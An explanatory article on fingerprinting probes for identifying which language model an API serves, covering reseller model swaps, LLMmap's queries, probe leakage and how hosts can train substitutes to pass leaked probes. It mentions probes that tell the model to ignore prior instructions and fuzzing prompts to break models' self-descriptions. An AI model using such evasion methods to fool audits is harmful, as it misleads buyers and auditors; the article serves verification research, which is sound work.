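# Fingerprinting questions for language models: why fixed sets fail once they leak, and how to design sets that resist it

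## What is a fingerprinting question, and who needs one?

A fingerprinting question, or *probe*, is a prompt sent to a language model to help identify it from its answer. The probes used in one test form a *probe set*. The *auditor* sends the probes and judges the answers. The *host* runs the model under test and can see, log and alter any prompt or answer.

Probes work because models differ in how likely they are to give each possible answer. For any prompt, a model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over whole answers to each prompt, and the same prompt sent twice may produce two different answers. Developers train models on different data with different methods, so these distributions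 differ between models. Suppose two models are asked for a random number from 1 to 10, and one returns 7 eight times in ten while the other returns it three times in ten. A single 7 favours the first model by less than three to one, which is weak evidence, but the answers to a handful of such prompts together make strong evidence.

An auditor who could read the model's probabilities directly would need fewer prompts, but buyers of model access rarely can. They reach the model through an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another) and usually get only text back. *API-TAIL* (2026) is an auditing method designed for this situation. The response may also include a model name, but the host writes that name.

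### Buyers, developers and security testers

Buyers have the clearest need for fingerprinting questions. Many of them use a relay, a reseller that forwards prompts to models on other companies' machines and decides which model answers each request. A relay can charge for the *target model*, the one the buyer is testing for, and serve a cheaper *substitute model* under its name. *KBF* (2026), another audit method, traces the incentive to the price gap between flagship and budget models. The security firm Team Cymru counted more than 80,000 relay servers that help users in China reach American models, according to Help Net Security's *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (2026). The count does not measure how many of those relays swap models. Researchers at the identity-security firm Okta warned that grey-market sellers may promise a frontier model and deliver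 a lesser one. But a suspiciously low price does not prove a swap. The seller at the centre of The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access While Its Operator Sees Every Customer* (2026) charged 5–15% of the official price and apparently still forwarded prompts to Anthropic's real models.

The same question applies to conventional hosts. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier audit of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's open Llama models, where an endpoint is one model as sold by one host. Eleven endpoints returned text that differed statistically from the reference. Buyers pay for more than the right model, though, and no fingerprint would catch a discrepancy in token counts. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found five relays that reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical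 requests.

Developers worry that someone else is serving their model under another name. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of copyright auditing, reports that fingerprint comparison helped reveal a Stanford student group's plagiarism of a model called MiniCPM. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) claims that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE derives from Qwen-2.5 14B. This claim is based on the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so it needs no questions. Developers need questions when the suspected copier keeps the weights private and offers only an API. Unlike a dishonest seller, who wants the test to identify the model as the target, the copier wants it to identify a different model.

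Security testers want to know which model an application such as a customer-service chatbot uses, because many attacks work best against one version. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) took the idea for *LLMmap* from Nmap, a network scanner that identifies a remote computer's operating system from its replies to unusual packets. The tester often has no official copy of the application for comparison and must identify the model from a long list of candidates.

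All three can use a *natural fingerprint*, a difference in a model's behaviour that nobody put there. A developer can also use an *implanted fingerprint*. Before release, the developer trains the model to give a prearranged answer to a secret prompt, or to carry some other hidden signal, and later checks the suspect model for it. Implanting requires extra training, may degrade the model and does not help with a model already in circulation. The terminology is not settled. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, uses "intrinsic" and "invasive" fingerprinting, while Shao and colleagues reserve "fingerprinting" for the natural kind and call the implanted kind "watermarking".

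### One test from start to finish

The auditor first chooses probes. Pasquini and colleagues require that answers to a good probe differ widely between models and that they stay similar when the same model runs under different settings. These settings include the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, and the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the host places before the user's text. A probe that meets only the first requirement is of little use, because the auditor cannot tell a new model from a new system prompt.

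The auditor also needs to know how the target model answers. The auditor can run a local copy of an open model, but usually queries a closed one through a trusted endpoint, normally the developer's own. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests relays by comparing them with such an endpoint. The auditor then sends the probes to the host, collects the answers and applies a *decision rule*, the calculation that turns answers into a verdict.

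A count of matches is the simplest rule. Take 10 probes, each with an expected answer, and let the host pass if at least 7 answers match. Suppose the target model matches each probe with probability 0.95 and a substitute with probability 0.30, independently from probe to probe. If $p$ is the probability of a match, then

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=7}^{10} \binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k}.$$

For the target model this comes to about 99.9%, and for the substitute about 1%. The other 0.1% for the target is the rate of *false rejection*, or judging the target model to be something else. The substitute's 1% is the rate of *false acceptance*, or judging a substitute to be the target model. Raising the pass mark reduces false acceptance but increases false rejection. With a pass mark of 6 matches, the substitute passes 4.7% of the time. With a pass mark of 8, it passes only 0.16% of the time, but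 an honest host fails 1.2% of tests.

These odds are good for ten questions, but they depend on assumptions that a host can break without knowing the probes. One is that a single model answers every request. If the host diverts a random tenth of its requests to the substitute, the chance of a match on each probe falls only to 0.885, and the host passes about 98% of the time. A host that diverts half still passes about 45% of the time. Catching a small diversion takes many more prompts. *API-TAIL* uses 200, and in simulated audits with real API responses it had at least a 69% chance of detecting a 10% diversion in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test setting.

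The figure of 0.95 for the target is also an assumption, and it can fail even when hosts are honest. Hosts choose their own temperatures and add system prompts, mostly without telling anyone. When Wang and colleagues put extra system prompts in front of five models and changed nothing else, two established tests that compare text wrongly rejected the model in 67% and 53% of cases. Their own test, which records which of several equivalent software tools a model picks, did so in 7%. Hardware and software matter too. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) compared providers that sold the same model and flagged 14 of 15 pairs as different. They attribute the differences to quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save money) and to the low-level code that does the arithmetic. Whether a buyer should call a heavily quantized model a substitute depends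 on what the seller promised, but answers that differ from the reference don't by themselves show that another model wrote them.

### LLMmap's eight queries

LLMmap is the standard example of a *fixed* probe set, meaning that every test reuses the same queries. Pasquini and colleagues collected about 50 candidate queries, some of their own and some that ChatGPT generated from those. They then used a greedy search, which takes the best single step each time, to choose 8 that work well together. A query that is weak alone can be worth including because it may separate two models that the stronger queries can't tell apart.

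The most obvious queries ask for the model's name or maker. The answers are unreliable as statements of fact. Developers often train on text from other companies' models, so SOLAR-10.7B gives its name as GPT-3 and Phi-3-mini gives its name as GPT-4. A host can also put any name in the system prompt. But a wrong answer can still help identify a model if the error is characteristic of it. Phi-3-mini's "GPT-4", for example, distinguishes it from Phi-3-medium, which answers "Phi". "Who created you?" was the most consistent query of this type. Related queries ask when the developer last updated the model or how large its training set was. The replies are often invented, but they differ between versions.

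Other queries provoke a refusal by asking for something harmful. The wording of refusals varies between models and changes little with the system prompt, so these queries meet both requirements. Milder questions on ethical or disputed subjects, such as whether climate change is real, get a longer stock answer. Malformed prompts, such as a greeting in three languages at once, show which language the model falls back on. Some queries also include an instruction to ignore whatever came before, which is meant to reduce the influence of the host's system prompt. Adding this instruction to one question about the model's creator raised accuracy by 4%.

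LLMmap's decision rule is a trained classifier. An existing language network converts each query and its answer into a list of numbers, and a second, small network of about 8 million parameters combines the results from all eight queries. The *closed-set* version outputs one of 42 known model versions. The *open-set* version outputs a signature, and the auditor identifies the model by finding the nearest signature in a database. The auditor can add new models to this database without retraining.

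The classifier was trained and tested on simulated applications, which ran each of the 42 models with 75 different combinations of sampling settings, system prompts and surrounding frameworks. No combination was used for both training and testing. The closed-set version named the right model in 95% of cases on average, or 90% with only the first three queries. The open-set version reached 91%. For models that were left out of training and had only their signatures added to the database, average accuracy was 81%. This figure is the closest to everyday use, since new models appear faster than anyone retrains a classifier.

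These results cover 2024 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, on hosts that did not interfere with the test. They are also averages for picking one model out of 42, which is not quite the buyer's question. The weakest closed-set result, about 85%, was for Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which the classifier mainly confused with close relatives such as Smaug, a fine-tuned version of the same model. Close relatives are plausible substitutes, so the test may be less reliable for a buyer than the average suggests.

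### The audit of unofficial resellers

In *Real Money, Fake Models* (March 2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues audited what they call shadow APIs, services that sell access to well-known models through undisclosed routes. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers, so a wrong model name can lead to wrong research results as well as wasted money. They tested three of the services, chosen for popularity, accessibility and range, and bought access to the same eight models on each (three from OpenAI, three from Google and two from DeepSeek), for a total of 24 endpoints. They extended LLMmap's database with newer models and ran its default queries.

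Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) failed identification, and these failures were of different kinds. Another three were identified as the right model, but their results were unusually far from the official model's.

| Advertised model | Closest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 2 |
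| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 1 |

Four of the matches are small open models where the buyer ordered a much more capable one, which is the fraud buyers fear. In the last two rows, the match is a larger and more expensive model than the buyer ordered. A seller who wants to save money has no reason to make that substitution, and it seems at least as likely that the classifier confused two models from the same family.

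Classifier error cannot easily explain the whole count, though. Zhang and colleagues set up six test endpoints, three serving the advertised model and three serving a known substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged an endpoint serving the advertised model in 3% of trials and missed a substitute in 5%. At a 3% error rate, 24 correctly labeled endpoints would produce fewer than one mismatch on average. But the error rate may differ for real relays, which may alter prompts or settings in ways the test endpoints did not.

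A fingerprint match, in the paper's words, "supports but does not prove" the identity of the model behind an endpoint, and the GPT-5 endpoints show why. On two services they matched GLM-4-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. Yet their accuracy on AIME 2025, a competition-level mathematics test, was only 2 to 8 percentage points below that of the official GPT-5. Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size to GLM-4-9B, solved about 3% of the same test, so GLM-4-9B probably did not produce those mathematics answers. Perhaps the relays sent different requests to different models, or perhaps the real substitute was missing from the database and GLM-4-9B was merely the nearest entry. A separate statistical comparison of answers found that both endpoints differed from official GPT-5, but it remains unclear which model or models they used.

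Passing a fingerprinting test doesn't guarantee that a model performs as well as it does on the official API. Gemini 2.5 Flash was correctly identified on all three services, but its accuracy on a set of medical exam questions dropped from about 84% on the official API to about 37%. The authors guess that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning cut back.

The audit gives good evidence that many of these 24 endpoints were not equivalent to the official ones between September and December 2025, and fair evidence that several ran a different model. It is not enough to estimate a rate for the other 14 services or for the market. Even for the three services tested, the true rate could be higher than 45.83%, because LLMmap's default queries were already public and a reseller who had prepared for them could have passed.

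## How do the questions become known?

LLMmap's queries are published, so a host can read them to prepare for the test. A probe that the host knows before the test is a *leaked probe*. Hosts can also learn probes from the tests themselves, from a developer's proof of ownership, from other hosts, or by working out which probes a known method is likely to produce. Some of these routes reveal the exact prompts, and others reveal only the general kind. The host may also learn which answers the auditor expects.

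### Publication

Researchers release their probes so that others can repeat the work. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers to trivial requests, such as a random number from 1 to 100, a favourite colour or the result of a coin flip. The test sends ten such requests in four languages, many times each, and compares how often each answer comes up. Bruckner released the prompts, about 326,000 raw responses and the analysis code. A host that downloads all this has the questions, the frequency of each of the target model's answers and the code used to reach the verdict. A host no longer even needs the download, because *How to Verify an LLM API Is Real*, a page from the software vendor Tosea, links to a database that lists each model's favourite numbers and colours on a separate page.

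Commercial checkers also publish how they reach a verdict. BazaarLink's *AI API Relay Integrity Test* compares answers with those of the claimed model's relatives and of other model families. It reports a swap only if it has reference answers for the claimed model and another family fits clearly better. A host can learn from that page where the test is weakest. In their audit of unofficial resellers, Zhang and colleagues recommend flagging an endpoint if its LLMmap signature lies more than 1.25 times as far from the reference as the official model's does. Once the probes and the pass mark are public, a host can keep adjusting its endpoint and rerunning the test until it passes.

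Auditors can publish less than this. The probes in *KBF* are questions about obscure numerical facts. The target model gives a stable answer to each, sometimes a wrong one, that other models tend not to share. The release includes scripts that generate new probes, so a host learns how the probes are made but not which ones the next audit will use.

### Use

Every test sends its probes to the host being tested, which can store each prompt in full. The prompts do not include the expected answers, but the host can get those by querying the official model. *KBF* assumes that a dishonest relay can do this like anyone else. One full run of its probes costs about $0.67 on GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model it covers, so a host that had logged such an audit could collect the model's answers for roughly the same price.

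Distinguishing the probes from customers' prompts is harder for the host. LLMmap's greeting in three languages is conspicuous. Bruckner's questions, such as a request for a random colour, look ordinary one at a time, but one suggested audit sends each of 16 prompts 15 times, and few customers repeat such a prompt that often.

Repeated testing makes it easier for a host to identify the questions. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers who rely on a reseller to send a fixed subset of LLMmap queries every day or every few thousand requests, because a relay can change the model behind an endpoint at any time and a single check would miss the change. But a host that keeps logs will then see the same few prompts day after day. Single-use probes would avoid this repetition, and a later section examines how well they work.

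The seller under test may not be the only party that sees the probes. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a network of proxy servers, token resellers and model routers between developers and official APIs. Any server that handles the text of a request can keep a copy. The auditor also sends the probes to the official API to collect reference answers. This is harmless when the suspect is a reseller, but a developer could also quietly serve a weaker variant of its own model to save money, a possibility that Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) take seriously in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*. In that case, the developer receives the whole probe set before the test begins.

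### Proof of ownership

A developer can keep an implanted fingerprint secret until they need to use it. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) explains that when a developer uses a secret prompt and its answer to prove that someone has copied a model, they reveal both, and any other host with a copy can then block that prompt.

One pair is rarely enough for a proof, because a single match could be luck. In their main experiments, Nasery and colleagues choose each response at random from three plausible but uncommon tokens. As long as the random choice stays secret, an unrelated model gives the chosen token with probability at most 1/3. The chance that it matches all of 13 pairs is then at most

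$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{13} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}600{,}000}.$$

A proof of that strength uses up 13 pairs. The developer could keep them from other hosts by showing them to a judge in confidence, but the accused host would still see them, because its API has to receive the prompts for the demonstration to work. Nasery and colleagues therefore treat a pair as public after one test and implant many pairs, 24,576 in a model with 8 billion parameters.

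### Sharing between hosts

One host can send another a list of the prompts it has identified. Resellers are well placed to do this. Of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified, 11 run on OneAPI or its offshoot NewAPI, open-source programs for reselling model access. If one of these operators wrote a filter for known probes, the others could probably use it with little change, although the audit reports no such filter.

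Resellers may also share a supplier. On medical questions put to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the three resellers that Zhang and colleagues tested gave the same answer as the official API in 49.57% to 49.65% of cases, a narrow range for services run by different people. The audit could not establish the cause. The resellers may have used similar settings or bought from the same source. If they bought from the same source, an auditor who tests all three shows the probes to one supplier three times.

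Hosts that pool their models can detect implanted fingerprints. A developer who licenses a model to several companies may put different secret pairs into each copy to trace a leak to one licensee. Nasery and colleagues note that a coalition of licensees can run every incoming prompt on all of its copies. If the copies disagree, the prompt may well be a fingerprint, and the coalition can refuse to answer it. The proposed defence puts each pair into a random subset of copies, so that the members of any small coalition share some pairs and their copies agree on those. With 2,048 licensed copies and three colluders, the defence identified a colluder almost every time once each copy carried about 500 pairs. The guarantee assumes that a coalition gives the answer on which all its copies agree. The number of pairs needed rises steeply with the size of the coalition, but larger coalitions also need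 more computation, because every member's copy has to process every prompt.

### Inference from the method

A host that has seen none of an auditor's probes can still work out what kind of prompt the auditor draws from, called the *probe distribution*. Zhang, Li and Wang study a host that knows the probe distribution and the decision rule but not the auditor's list of prompts. Such a host can write its own prompts of the same kind and train on them.

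How useful it is for a host to guess the questions depends on the method. A host that knows an auditor will ask about the model's name, maker and training date can anticipate much of the test. If it knows only that *KBF* asks about obscure numbers, it can run the released scripts against the official model, but the resulting questions may differ from the auditor's. The auditor can also mix several kinds of prompt. *Trust from afar*, a study on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, tested a responder that switched its behaviour to defeat challenges in which a token repeats. A single challenge that combined different kinds of prompt was enough to expose the responder.

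### Leakage that nobody intends

Probes can also leak by accident, without a host trying to learn them. Developers collect training text from the web, which now includes papers, code and databases that list probes alongside many models' answers. A developer with no interest in fingerprinting could therefore train a model on them. A brief search found no documented case, and the effect is hard to predict because a web page saying that GPT-4o often answers 42 can teach a model that fact without teaching it to answer 42 itself.

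Questions could also leak through grey-market relays. The headline of *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* lists distillation, which means training one model on another's output, among middlemen's activities. If a relay supplied its logs for distillation, they would include any auditor's probes and the answers, even if nobody had noticed the probes. This is conjecture, and no source confirms that it has happened.

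There is much better evidence that models pick up other models' answers, including the wrong names that some give when asked "What model are you?" Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this confusion in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*. They recorded each model's true identity and prepared 50 starting prompts about details such as its development team, industry and location. They then used GPTFuzz, an open-source program, to rewrite the prompts repeatedly to find versions that got past the model's usual self-description. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer contradicted the recorded facts.

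The study reports three scores. The *loose* score is the share of attempts that produced any contradiction about identity. The *strict* score counts only answers in which the model claims to be another known model. The *hard* score counts an answer only if it contains an identity keyword and the prompt does not, because a model may repeat a name it has just read. When the researchers checked samples from four of the models by hand, they agreed with 78–90% of the contradictions the judge had flagged under the loose score and 96–100% under the strict score.

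GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most contradictory answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao-Pro gave almost none. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.34 on the loose measure, 0.25 on the strict one and 0.07 on the hard one, which suggests that many of its false claims followed a hint in the prompt. Qwen-Max often mentioned Claude, while the open Qwen2.5 models mostly mentioned GPT. A program had tuned the prompts to cause this error, so ordinary customers would see it less often.

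Lee and colleagues also compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with the *instruct* versions that developers make from them by further training on how to respond to users. The strict scores were:

| Model | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.208 | 0.001 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.171 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.211 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.160 | 0.069 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.288 | 0.082 |

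The study concludes that base models show "higher levels of distillation". This is doubtful, because developers build the instruct model on top of the base model, so it inherits whatever the base model absorbed. It seems more likely that later training taught the model its proper name and hid the confusion. If so, a right name is no evidence that a developer didn't copy another model, and copying is also hard to infer from a wrong name. The table also shows auditors how easily the answer to an identity question can change while the underlying model stays largely the same.

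The resemblance extends beyond names to the answers themselves. Lee and colleagues had a judge model rate, from 1 to 5, how closely various models' answers resembled those of one version of GPT-4o. An earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24, Qwen-Max 4.17 and Llama-3.1-70B 3.63. Good answers to the same question will resemble each other to some extent, so the scores do not prove copying. But if models learn from one another's answers, the differences that natural fingerprints rely on will shrink, and false acceptance will become more common even among hosts that never tried to cheat.

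### Kerckhoffs's principle and the case for disclosure

*Kerckhoffs's principle*, a standard rule in cryptography, is that a system should stay secure even when the opponent knows everything about it except a key. The rule exists because designs leak and are slow to replace, while a user can change a key in moments.

Zhang, Li and Wang apply the principle to fingerprinting. They argue that a credible audit has to disclose its method, classifier and queries so that others can verify it, and they call relying on hiding these "security by obscurity". In their own formal model, however, the host does not know which particular queries the auditor will draw, so the draw serves as the key. A fixed probe set has no such key. Its list of questions is both the method and the secret, so publishing the method for others to check also reveals the secret.

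Disclosure matters most to an accused company, which could hardly defend itself against a secret test. Bruckner found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, gave answers that the test could not distinguish from those of Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. The distance between the two models' answers was 0.141, about the same as the typical distance between two halves of one model's answers, 0.140. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding with possible innocent explanations, and Writer or anyone else can use the released data to contest it.

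Disclosure also exposes faulty tests. *KBF* ran the released code of several rival methods on 16 endpoints that served the model they claimed to. LLMmap wrongly flagged 5 of them (31%), compared with the 3% that Zhang and colleagues measured on their own test endpoints. The higher figure may be unfair, because the result favored *KBF*'s own method and LLMmap had to be adapted to the task. But the disagreement came to light only because LLMmap was public.

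The argument for secrecy is that a dishonest host gains more from seeing the questions than anyone else does. Many auditors also don't need to convince anyone of their findings. For example, a buyer deciding whether to keep paying a seller can use private questions and never explain the verdict. Academic auditors can have reasons for secrecy too. Zhang and colleagues did not contact the resellers during their audit because a warning could have changed how the endpoints behaved. Bruckner, by contrast, holds that publication "enables no attack". This is hard to reconcile with the same paper's threat model, which includes hosts that recognise published prompts and pass them to the real model. Bruckner answers that auditors can reword the questions endlessly. That may be right, but Bruckner leaves it to future work to test whether rewording preserves the fingerprint.

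An auditor can resolve part of the conflict by publishing the method in advance and releasing the probes and answers after the test. Others can then check the calculation, but they can't fully repeat the measurement, because the host has now seen the probes and may have changed the model behind the endpoint.

### Have resellers adapted?

A brief search found no reliable report of a reseller adapting to a known check, but there is evidence that sellers know the checks exist. Zhang and colleagues saw "model verification passed" badges on several providers' pricing pages, as well as new platforms that test relays for buyers. A badge shows that a seller expects customers to care about verification, but not how the seller passed or even that anyone ran a test.

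Vendors' own statements add little evidence. BazaarLink's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* reasonably lists among its limitations that an endpoint might treat detected test traffic differently from ordinary traffic, but it doesn't report observing this. Tosea's *LLM Fingerprint Verifier* promises that resellers "cannot detect or game" its probes, which it takes from Bruckner's method, although Bruckner claims only to make cheating harder. In *Our Users Ran 1,963 Real-World "Is This Model Real?" Checks*, Luo reports that 43.8% of users' checks with another tool came back fake. People who already distrust a seller are more likely to run such a check, and the figure doesn't measure whether any seller had prepared for it.

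The audit by Zhang and colleagues offers weak evidence that some resellers had not prepared for LLMmap's queries. The queries had been public since 2024, and 11 of the 24 endpoints still failed. The two puzzling GPT-5 endpoints are especially hard to explain as attempts to beat LLMmap, because a host trying to do that would have sent LLMmap's queries to the real GPT-5.

The endpoints that passed are no evidence either way, because a well-prepared substitute and the genuine model would both pass. An auditor could tell them apart by sending an endpoint both the published probes and new ones of the same kind, then checking whether it matches the target only on the published ones. Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap's default queries, so their fingerprint test did not allow that comparison.

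## What happens when a model is trained on the leaked questions?

A host that knows the probes can train a substitute model to answer them as the target model would. *Targeted training* means training a model on leaked probes, or on similar prompts, to change the test's verdict. The substitute can then pass the test with its other behavior almost unchanged, because a probe set covers very little of what a language model does.

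### From a sample to the whole model

Most buyers care about how a model will handle the work they send it, not how it answers "Who created you?" They use probes because models that agree on the probes usually agree on other prompts too. A probe set is a sample of a model's behaviour, and its results are informative only while agreement on the sample predicts agreement on other prompts.

If nobody has tampered with the models, two endpoints that give the same odd answers to ten unrelated prompts probably run the same weights, and so will behave alike on everything else. But once the prompts leak, a host can train a different model to give those ten answers. If it has, the auditor can't infer from the match how the model will answer an eleventh prompt.

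*Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) shows that an auditor checking a model for discrimination can need far more queries if the company can change the model after answering them. In one example, a model gives one of two answers to each of $n$ inputs, and the auditor wants to estimate a fairness measure to within 1/4. If the model stays the same, a small number of random queries gives a good enough estimate at least 90% of the time, however large $n$ is. If the company can change the model afterwards but must keep the answers it has already given, then after any set of up to $n/2$ queries, two models are still possible that agree on every answer so far and give opposite answers to every remaining input. With a million inputs, 500,000 queries would not be enough to rule out either model.

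*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) defines a plausible model as one that fits all the answers an auditor has collected. An audit is manipulation-proof only if switching between plausible models cannot change the measured property much. A short, fixed list of probes leaves very many plausible models, and a host that knows the list can choose the one that is cheapest to run.

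Unlike the model in that example, a language model can't answer each input fully independently of the others. All its answers come from the same weights, so training on one prompt also shifts its answers to others. How far the shift spreads is an empirical question. If it spread until the substitute answered every prompt as the target does, the two would be equivalent and the buyer would have little to complain about.

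The work a host must do to pass an audit also depends on whether it knows the exact queries in advance. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) compares a host that knows the audited queries with one that knows only the larger collection from which the auditor will draw them. The first can change the model's answers to the audited queries alone, so its work grows with the size of the audit. The second has to improve the model's answers across the whole collection to have a high chance of passing.

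### Six leaked probes out of ten

The earlier ten-probe test shows how quickly leaks add up. The target model matches each probe with probability 0.95, an untrained substitute with probability 0.30, and the host passes with at least 7 matches. Suppose that 6 of the 10 probes leak. Targeted training raises the substitute's chance of a match on each of those six to 0.95 and leaves the other four at 0.30. If $X$ is the number of matches on the leaked probes and $Y$ the number on the other four, then

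$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{j=3}^{6} P(X=j)\,P(Y \ge 7-j).$$

The sum starts at 3 because a substitute with fewer than three matches on the leaked probes cannot reach 7 even if it matches all the others. Going from $j=6$ down to $j=3$, the numbers are

$$0.735 \times 0.760 + 0.232 \times 0.348 + 0.031 \times 0.084 + 0.002 \times 0.008 \approx 0.642.$$

The substitute's chance of passing has risen from about 1% to about 64%. Most of the 64% comes from the first term, in which the substitute matches all six leaked probes and needs only one more match by chance among the other four. With three leaked probes the chance of passing is about 11%, and with eight it is about 97%. If all ten leak, it is about 99.9%, the same as for the target model.

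The target is about 3.2 times as likely as the substitute to match on an unleaked probe (0.95 divided by 0.30). On a leaked probe the two are equally likely to match, so a match is not evidence for either. Ten matches out of ten would favour the target by about 100,000 to 1 if no probes had leaked, but by only about 100 to 1 if six had.

Raising the pass mark doesn't fix the test. With a mark of 9, the substitute still passes about 6% of the time, and an honest host now fails about 9% of tests. Dropping the leaked probes and requiring 3 matches from the remaining four would work better. The target would then pass 98.6% of the time and the substitute 8.4%. However, the auditor would have to know which probes had leaked.

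These figures apply only if training doesn't change the substitute's 0.30 chance of matching the target on each of the four unleaked probes. If training raised that chance to 0.50, the substitute would pass about 86% of the time.

### Imitation and removal

A dishonest seller wants to *imitate* the target model, which leads to a false acceptance. Someone who has copied a developer's model wants to *remove* its fingerprint, which leads to a false rejection. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of fingerprinting and watermarking, calls these errors false matches and false misses.

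Removal is usually easier, because the copier can give any answer except the expected one. If a copier runs the target model itself and trains it never to give the expected answers to four leaked probes, at most six matches remain in the ten-probe test, and the model can't reach the pass mark of 7. With three leaked probes, the test still identifies the model about 70% of the time, and with two, about 94%.

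The developer could lower the pass mark to 5, which would catch the copier with four leaked probes about 97% of the time. But the test would then wrongly flag an unrelated model 15% of the time if that model matches each probe with probability 0.30. Implanted fingerprints ease this trade-off if unrelated models almost never give the secret answers.

A host can also remove identifying answers without training the model. Pasquini and colleagues simulated a host that replaced any answer containing a model's name, a vendor's name or typical refusal wording before it reached the tester. This cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half. Accuracy fell further when the replacement came from a randomly chosen model than when it was a stock sentence, because the other model's answer pointed to a wrong model while the stock sentence only withheld evidence. Neither replacement would help a dishonest seller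 much, because LLMmap would rarely mistake the model for the one the seller advertises.

Fine-tuning for some other purpose can leave a natural fingerprint largely intact. Wang and colleagues tested three Hermes chat models, which a developer made by giving three base models the same further training. Each Hermes model's choices of software tools stayed closer to those of its own base model than to those of the other Hermes models. Heavier retraining can change the fingerprint a good deal, even if nobody intends it. A Qwen3 model with extra training in step-by-step reasoning was about 14 times as far from four other Qwen3 models as those four were from one another.

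### How closely can a small model imitate a larger one?

Zhang, Li and Wang prove three results about the limits of targeted training that takes little compute. They consider a single layer of a model, which multiplies a list of numbers $x$ representing the text by a matrix of weights. This matrix is $W$ in the target and $W'$ in the substitute, and the difference between the two is $R = W - W'$. The host adds a trained correction $U$ to the substitute's matrix, which leaves an error of $(R-U)x$.

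To save money, the host uses a *low-rank* correction. The *rank* of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which its output can vary. For example, the outputs of a rank-2 matrix all lie on the same plane. A correction of rank $r$ can therefore fix the substitute's errors in only $r$ independent directions, but it has far fewer numbers to train than the full matrix.

The first result is that such a correction cannot make the small model match the larger one on every input. Suppose the target's matrix has rank 10, the substitute's has rank 6 and the correction has rank 2. The gap must have rank at least 4, because adding anything of lower rank to a rank-6 matrix could not produce rank 10. The correction cancels at most two of those four directions, so at least two remain. In general, if the ranks of $W$ and $W'$ differ by more than $r$, then

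$$\min_{U}\ \max_{\|x\|=1} \|(R-U)x\| \ \ge\ \sigma_{\min}(R) > 0.$$

The left side is the error that remains on the worst input of length 1 after the best possible correction. The term $\sigma_{\min}(R)$ on the right is the smallest non-zero *singular value* of the gap. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs along a set of perpendicular directions. An auditor with unlimited queries could search for the input that reveals the substitute. But the proof doesn't guarantee that a real prompt produces such an input, or that the error is large enough to change a word of the answer.

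An auditor uses a limited set of probes, not every possible input, and this helps the host. The internal representations of the probes spread out more in some directions than in others. Their *eigenvalues*, written $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, measure how much they spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Probes that resemble one another have a few large eigenvalues and many close to zero. According to the second result, the average squared error after the best correction is at most

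$$\|R\|^2 \sum_{i>r} \lambda_i,$$

where $\|R\|$ is the largest singular value of the gap. The host uses its $r$ directions where the probes vary most, so only the smaller eigenvalues count towards the bound.

Suppose a narrow probe set has eigenvalues of 10, 4, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, which add up to 16. A rank-2 correction removes the 10 and the 4, leaving 2. A more varied set with 100 eigenvalues of 0.16 has the same total, but a rank-2 correction removes only two of them, leaving 15.68. Zhang, Li and Wang argue that LLMmap is like the narrow set because its queries concentrate on a few themes, such as the model's identity.

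The bound is only an upper limit on the error, so it does not prove that the varied set is safe. The real error may be much smaller. If the gap between the two models had only three independent directions, a rank-2 correction would leave one of them, and the error on the varied set would be at most 0.16 times $\|R\|^2$ instead of 15.68 times. Varied probes remove one reason why imitation might be easy, but it may still be easy if the gap has few independent directions.

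The third result concerns the decision rule. A classifier also multiplies what it receives by a matrix, $C$, and can respond only to differences that survive this multiplication. The largest error that gets through, again after the best correction, is

$$\min_{U}\ \max_{\|x\|=1} \|C^{\top}(R-U)x\| = \sigma_{r+1}(C^{\top}R),$$

the $(r+1)$-th largest singular value of the gap as the classifier sees it. If $C$ has rank $r$ or less, this error is zero. A classifier that depends on only two combinations of the layer's outputs can't detect a substitute whose rank-2 correction gets those two right on every input, even if every other combination is wrong.

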